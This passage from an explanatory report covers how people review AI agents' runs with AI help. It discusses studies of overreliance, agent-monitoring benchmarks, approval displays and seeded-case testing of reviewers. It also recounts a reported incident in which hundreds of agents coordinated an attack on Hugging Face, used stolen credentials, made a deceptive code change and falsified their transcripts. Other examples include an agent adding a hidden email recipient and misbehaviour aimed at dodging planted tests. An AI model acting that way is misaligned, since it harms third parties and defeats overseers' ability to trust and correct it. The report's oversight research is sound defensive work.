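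The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and professional reviewers may behave differently. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, so they describe it as exploratory. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would keep people more alert than a queue with one unsafe request in a hundred.

Every statement the participants saw was correct, so the experiment measures how much a true statement helps, not whether people would notice a false one. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. In the other 11, it either missed the violation or lacked the evidence to decide. When the researchers withheld part of the log, it detected only 51.

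### Evidence without a verdict

Reviewers may do better if the assistant gives them evidence without its opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, as part of Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight. Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than the people themselves.

The task was to decide whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7 per cent of the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for a typical person working alone. The researchers concentrated on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. It was right on only 60.5 per cent of those, which left room for people to improve on its verdicts.

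Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the assistant's output. Unaided people were right 69.3 per cent of the time on the 280 sentences. People who saw only the search results and the selected quotes were right 73.3 per cent of the time. No other display, including the assistant's full output, improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

How much the assistant helped depended on whether its verdict was right. Where it was right, the quotes raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. Where it was wrong, people scored 64.0 per cent with the quotes and 61.5 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent where the assistant was right but lowered it significantly below the unaided level where it was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

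The published averages are slightly inconsistent. If the assistant was right on 60.5 per cent of the sentences, unaided scores of 71.3 per cent where it was right and 61.5 per cent where it was wrong imply an average of about 67.4, not the published 69.3. The benefit of the quotes may therefore be a couple of points larger or smaller than it looks.

The quotes also stopped helping in a later round, when the same pool of people had become better at the task and their unaided accuracy over the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. In that round, showing them the verdict and the assistant's confidence made them less accurate than giving them no assistance. An experienced auditor may similarly gain little from selected evidence, but seems less likely to be harmed by it than by a recommendation.

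Two follow-up studies showed people candidate answers instead of evidence alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

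Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on tasks that included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. To encourage independent thinking, the researchers showed participants up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without saying how confident the model was. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, the majority answer from groups of three was right 36.7 per cent of the time without help and 20.6 per cent with it. For unsafe agent plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent without help to 81.2 per cent with this method, and to 84.9 per cent with a second method, in which a model divided the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Accuracy on safe plans rose, which suggests that people became more willing to approve plans.

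These comparisons weren't randomised, and neither follow-up included a group that saw only evidence. But both fit the DeepMind result that an AI's answers help mainly when the AI is right.

### Finding the decisions that need checking

Evidence is useful only if it concerns the right part of the run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures how well models find decisions a user should check. In one example, an agent drops incomplete records and so changes the population its analysis describes, much as in the invented run.

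The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a software project's documentation, and the model has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't specify. In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but pass all existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user objected to a decision the agent had made. The model gets the session only up to the objection and has to identify that decision.

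Sun and colleagues tested eight models with the original material and then with an "evidence-grounded behaviour graph". Fixed code builds this graph without a language model. It groups each request with the agent's actions and responses and links every item to its source. The model then reads the grouped evidence and decides what to report. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the models located the relevant evidence.

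| Part | Range over eight models, original material | Range with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| SilentSwap | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

The FeedbackTrace score is the share of sessions in which the model cites at least one correct piece of evidence. Even the best models with the graph cited no correct evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions. A reviewer who opened only the cited steps could easily miss the decision in those sessions. For three of the models, the average score with the original material fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third to 0.53.

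Finding the evidence didn't guarantee that a model understood it. GPT-5.6 Terra cited correct evidence in 58 sessions with the graph and 54 without it, but its descriptions of the decisions matched the reference descriptions no better. A tool that gives the reviewer the right evidence with a poor explanation could still be useful, provided the reviewer reads the evidence.

AgentMonBench tests models, not the people who would use their findings. Sun and colleagues also added the graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In each task, Codex disclosed a problem that it hadn't disclosed without the added review, such as validation data leaking into training. These five selected cases show that the approach can work, but they don't show how often it does.

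### The real effect beside the agent's description

People asked to approve an agent's action often read the agent's own description of it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose that a program outside the agent's control should write the main text of the request from the tool call. The agent may add an explanation, but it appears in a separate box labelled as untrusted. After approval, the program executes exactly the call it displayed.

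In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden recipient and describes the email truthfully except for that addition, so its description looks fine. The proposed card shows both recipients and the total number, which lets the reviewer compare it with the request in seconds.

Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. Across all the attacks, the card raised the models' catch rate from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. In a separate simulation of an approver who compares the text with the task, false descriptions succeeded in 54 per cent of cases with the agent's text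 and 3 per cent with the card.

Every approver in these tests was a language model or a simple simulation, and Kodathala and colleagues state that their results are not evidence about how often people catch attacks. A person who has clicked through 50 prompts may not compare every line of a card with the task, as a model does each time.

The card also works best when the call shows the whole effect, such as who will receive an email or how much will be paid. At step 112 of the invented run, even an accurate card would show only the name of a script. To show what the script changes, a program would have to run it on a copy of the data and compare the files before and after.

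### True statements that leave something out

An assistant can link every statement to genuine evidence and still mislead. For the invented run it might write:

- Six records lack a reference answer (step 109).
- clean_eval.py removes records that cause errors (step 112).
- The failing test now passes (step 112).
- The agent regenerated the results table (step 171).

All four lines are true, and a reviewer could confirm them in two minutes without learning that 34 of the removed records were sound or that the score had changed. The list also implies that nothing else in the run matters, but no link supports that claim. Checking it means reading the other steps, which takes about as long as reviewing the run without an assistant, so links save time on checking the stated claims but not on checking for omissions.

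Opening a few extra steps at random doesn't help much. Four of the 180 steps are relevant to the deletion. A reviewer who opens ten random steps has a 21 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the four, and would then have to recognise that it matters.

Someone or something therefore has to choose which events to show, and that choice needs as much scrutiny as the explanation's wording. The DeepMind assistant chose its own quotes. Its mistakes were unintentional, and its quotes could be useful even when its verdict was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with quotes chosen to mislead them.

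A team can take part of the choice away from the model by setting rules before the run. Besides comparing the results table before and after, the team could show every recorded operation that contributed to each final result. In the invented run, that rule would select step 112 without any model judging it important. But it would miss an agent that sent private data to an outside website, because that action doesn't contribute to the results table. The team would need another rule for anything that leaves the system.

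### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows what happens to these safeguards in a real audit. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security exercises coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and one person from Redwood examine the record at its offices for six days over three visits.

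The record consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the record, often with each agent directing a tree of others, and return the passages that seemed most important. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible without AI help in the time they had.

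The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. People spot-checked as much as they could, but found the quoted messages and reasoning hard to interpret without the surrounding context. The evidence was available but still took a lot of work to verify, and the investigators say they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

METR describes three consequences, the first of which is undetected error. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these mistakes for a while and expect that others remain. They think human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of them.

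The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with an innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR found no outright lie in either account and no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate, but it considers the first account substantially misleading.

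Finally, the investigators had no protection against deliberate deception by the analysis agent. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies from it during the analysis, but isn't confident that it would have detected them.

Links to evidence can't solve these problems if the evidence is unreliable. The agents had falsified some entries in their transcripts, and METR can't rule out changes that it didn't detect. A reviewer who follows a link to a false entry will confirm a false claim, probably with more confidence than if there had been no link. Both the consequence screen and Kodathala and colleagues' card therefore assume that the agent can't modify the program that keeps the record. A team that copies either design has to ensure this, for instance by logging tool calls on a separate machine that the agent can't write to.

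It also helps to have two records from different places. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and they learned that most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In the invented run, a reviewer could compare the transcript with the repository's change history, which would show the old results table even if the transcript didn't, provided the agent had no permission to rewrite that history.

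## Testing whether assisted reviewers still catch problems

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found some of their analysis agents' errors by spot-checking and expect that others remain, but they can't say how many. A team that runs assisted audits every week has the same problem, because its ordinary records show only how many runs reviewers approved and how long the reviews took, not how many of the approved runs were bad.

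The team has to test its reviewers rather than rely on how sure they say they are, because confident reviewers can still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They made generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread such evidence when they had it.

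### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a run that the team knows to be bad and places in the review queue without telling the reviewer. The share of seeded cases that reviewers reject directly measures the catch rate.

The team can make a seed by changing one thing in a run that people have checked thoroughly. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, follows this order: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified reference copy, then introduce a single known error. For the invented run, the team could start from a version in which the agent left the evaluation data alone and insert the script that drops 40 records. The team should also plant some known good runs to measure the false rejection rate.

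Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and tells the screener as soon as they respond whether the item was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

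Screeners who caught more of the inserted images also caught more of the real items used in covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. Seeds can therefore separate better reviewers from worse ones. But screeners found 79 per cent of the covert items, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 per cent on the inserted images shouldn't be expected to find 90 per cent of actual threats.

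One reason is that some seeds look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found that one in six images had visible flaws, though these had only a small effect on detection. Screeners may also have recognised images they had seen before. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, but it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

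Another weakness of seeds in agent audits is that somebody has to think of the fault. A team that plants altered results tables learns whether its reviewers notice altered results tables, but much less about whether they would notice a kind of misconduct nobody has seen yet. Replaying real past failures makes the seeds more realistic but still tests reviewers only on known kinds of failure.

The assistant may also treat a seed differently from a real run. A capable model might notice that a transcript has been edited, for example because a file's size doesn't match its contents, and describe the planted fault candidly while slanting its accounts of real runs. The catch rate on seeds would then be high but wouldn't apply to the runs the team is worried about. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly warns that selective misbehaviour may avoid test items planted to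 catch cheating by AI systems.

Seeding also affects the reviewers. People are less likely to spot rare things, so extra bad runs in the queue may keep them alert. That is useful, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the team keeps planting seeds.

### How many cases a test needs

If reviewers miss a share m of bad runs, and their misses are independent, the probability that they catch all of n seeds is

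P(no misses) = (1 − m)ⁿ

If reviewers miss 5 per cent of seeds, the probability that they catch all 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. A team whose reviewers catch all 59 can say with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of such cases. With 58 seeds the probability is 5.1 per cent, just above the 5 per cent cutoff. If the reviewers miss one seed, the team needs 93 to support the same claim. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, the team needs 299 seeds and no misses.

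At the speed-up of 1.35 used earlier, an assisted review takes about 30 minutes instead of 40, so a team with 40 hours a week can review 81 runs. Reviewing 59 seeds would take 29 of those hours. If the team makes one in ten of the runs it reviews a seed, it reviews a tenth fewer other runs each week and needs just over seven weeks to get through all 59 seeds.

Few reviewers are likely to pass such a strict test. Even someone who misses only 1 bad run in 100 would fail it 45 per cent of the time. A more practical aim is to find out whether the assistant has changed the catch rate, by giving one group of seeds to assisted reviewers and another to unassisted ones. For catch rates s₁ and s₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

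n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Seeded cases per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 1,531 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 44% | 150 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 60% and 20% | 20 |

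A fall in the catch rate from 60 to 44 per cent matters to a team that samples, because it cancels a 1.35-times speed-up. Detecting a smaller fall, from 60 to 50 per cent, takes 770 seeds in all. Reviewing half of them without assistance would take 257 hours and the other half with assistance 190 hours, which would use all of the team's review time for more than 11 weeks.

The last of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* is weak evidence that the new display does no harm, because it had only a dozen participants. They judged 24 wrong answers with each display and caught 13 in both cases. If the new display had really lowered the catch rate from 54 to 30 per cent, a comparison of this size would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

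Several verdicts from one person also give less information than the same number from different people. If 35 reviewers judge 11 seeds each, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the 385 verdicts give about as much information as 193 independent ones. A team can recover much of this loss by having every reviewer judge some seeds with the assistant and some without, then comparing each person's assisted and unassisted results.

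Scoring individual reviewers also takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see about 100 inserted images before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If the score has consequences for the person, they advise at least 80 per cent, which took 214 images on average. With eight seeds a week shared among four reviewers, each person would take about a year to reach 100. The team can use pooled results much sooner to judge the assistant or the procedure.

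### Reviewing some runs without the assistant

A random sample of real runs can reveal failures that seeds miss because nobody imagined them. The team draws the sample only after the assistant has prepared an account of every run, so the assistant can't know which runs will get an independent check. One person reviews each sampled run with the account, another reviews it without the account, and a third settles any disagreement.

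Suppose the unassisted reviewers catch 20 bad runs and the assisted reviewers catch 12 of the same 20. The assisted catch rate is about 60 per cent, provided the two groups' misses are unrelated. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, the true rate is lower, because faults that both groups miss never appear in the results.

Bad runs are rare, so this comparison needs many reviews. If 5 per cent of runs are bad and an unassisted reviewer catches 60 per cent of those, catching 20 takes 667 unassisted reviews on average, or 444 hours. If the assisted reviewer catches 12 of those 20, the 95 per cent interval for that catch rate still runs from 36 to 81 per cent. For most teams this comparison is too slow to measure a catch rate precisely, but each bad run that only the unassisted reviewer catches shows what kind of fault the account left out, and the team can use it to make new seeds.

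### Wrong accounts on known runs

If a reviewer misses an ordinary planted fault, the test doesn't show why. To measure overreliance, the team can attach a deliberately wrong account to a run with a known fault, then compare the catch rate with that of reviewers who get an accurate account of the same run or none.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran a test of this kind with 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people without the AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw its suggestion and explanation. Across all meals, however, the AI raised accuracy from 42 to 56 per cent.

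A wrong account should differ from an accurate one as little as possible, or reviewers may notice the style rather than the error. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, reversed the opinions in Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews but kept the structure, so that a camera's autofocus was described as slow instead of fast. For the invented run, the team could write that the agent removed 6 malformed records when it had removed 40. The team should also test accounts that mislead only by omission, such as "cleaned the evaluation data".

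These tests take more preparation than ordinary seeds. Somebody has to write each false account, and a reviewer who has seen a run once can't judge it again with a different account. The team also has to correct the reviewer afterwards and make sure nobody acts on the false account. Whether a person or a model writes them, these accounts may be less persuasive than those from a model that has learned which omissions its reviewers overlook. A good result therefore shows resistance only to accounts about as misleading as the ones in the test.

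### Recording a view before reading the account

If the tests show that reviewers rely too much on the account, the team can change the procedure, for example by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tried three. Participants either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

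On the meals the AI got wrong, these designs raised the share of participants who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent and lowered the share who followed the AI's mistake from 64 to 48 per cent. People with no AI still did much better, with 49 per cent picking the right ingredient. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best of them. Participants who liked and trusted the system more also did worse on its mistakes, so a satisfaction survey could lead a team to choose the wrong design.

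Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed (the "what if" group), some did both and some did neither. According to the abstract, identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. In the results, however, people who did this accepted significantly fewer faulty outputs than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither exercise.

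A second analysis in the same paper adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and it links the question about assumptions to lower accuracy than no question. It also ranks tasks with planted errors as easier than the others, the opposite of the unadjusted results, so it may contain a coding mistake. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, in which three forcing steps didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

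Recording a view first is still useful as a measurement, because it shows how far the account moves the reviewer:

weight of advice = (final view − initial view) / (assistant's view − initial view)

If a reviewer first puts the chance that a run is acceptable at 20 per cent, the assistant's estimate is 80, and the reviewer ends at 50, the weight on the assistant's advice is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people assessing pathology images, the average weight was 0.51. It was about the same whether or not the advice would improve the participant's answer, and higher when participants were short of time. Writing down a first view evidently doesn't prevent anchoring, but it leaves a record that the team can examine.

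The order in which reviewers see the material may also matter. Wang and colleagues had 278 people rate products after reading an AI summary and customers' own reviews, in one order or the other. The summaries had more influence when people read them first. The customers' reviews had about as much influence in either position, and only they could change an opinion people had already formed from the other source. Participants rated the customers' reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. Shopping is very different from auditing, but the finding supports showing reviewers the results tables and the script before the summary.

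### Loss of skill, and the cost of preventing it

Reviewers may also get worse at the job over months of relying on an assistant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers currently build and deploy agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

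They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent, simplified plans, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more such plans. Wen and colleagues demonstrated the training part of this loop in their experiment, where training on approval made wrong answers harder to catch.

The evidence for loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and self-reports from people who use these tools. They also cite interviews with developers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu. An observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same hospitals, and brain activity during essay writing doesn't show whether someone can still audit a transcript. None of this evidence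 comes from tracking auditors of agents over time. Still, the claim is plausible enough to justify testing for a decline, which a team can do by having its reviewers look for seeded problems without AI assistance every few months.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also argue that better tools won't solve the problem, because no interface can make up for sessions that are too long.

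Their remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and regular practice without AI. Seeds can show when a reviewer needs a break, since testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. That interval suits X-ray images but may be too short for a transcript that takes half an hour to understand.

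A team can also rotate the assistants, so that no single model's habits affect every account. If reviewers reject noticeably fewer runs with one assistant than with another on similar work, the team has a reason to investigate. But rotation gives reviewers less chance to learn each assistant's typical mistakes.

On a fixed budget, the most important objection is that slower review covers fewer runs, which Mitchell and colleagues don't discuss. The table is based on the team that covers 81 runs a week with an assistant, with an assumed catch rate of 50 per cent. It shows the catch rate the team would need after each change to catch as many bad runs as before.

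| Change | Runs covered per week | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 50% |
| Half a day of unassisted reviews | 79 | 51% |
| Ten minutes' break in every hour | 67 or 68 | 60% |
| Full unassisted reading before each account | At most 60 | At least 67.5% |

Practice takes little time away from reviewing because the reviewers practise on real runs. In four hours they get through six runs instead of eight, and those six also count towards the unassisted comparison sample. Breaks are worth the time only if they keep the catch rate from falling. Requiring a full reading before every account removes the whole speed-up, so it makes sense only for a small number of high-stakes runs. For other runs, the reviewer can take a shorter first step and record a provisional view from selected evidence. At an approval gate, these measures add review hours or lengthen waits instead of reducing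 coverage.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working towards the measure. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Reviewers under the same pressure might learn to recognise seeded faults rather than real ones, which would raise the catch rate without improving the audits.

### Legal duties and published catch rates

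Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override it, and remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on that output. A company could train its staff to recognise this bias and still not know how often they accept a wrong recommendation.

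These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that amendments now in force have moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a research repository would probably fall under neither annex.

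Anthropic's 13.6 per cent catch rate is for testers who had no assistant, and OpenAI's CriticGPT study tested contractors on bugs planted in short pieces of code. Neither shows how often a laboratory's own staff catch bad agent runs when they work from a model's account of them. Outsiders would need that rate, and the number and kinds of seeded cases behind it, before they could treat a laboratory's assisted reviews as evidence that its agents behaved well.
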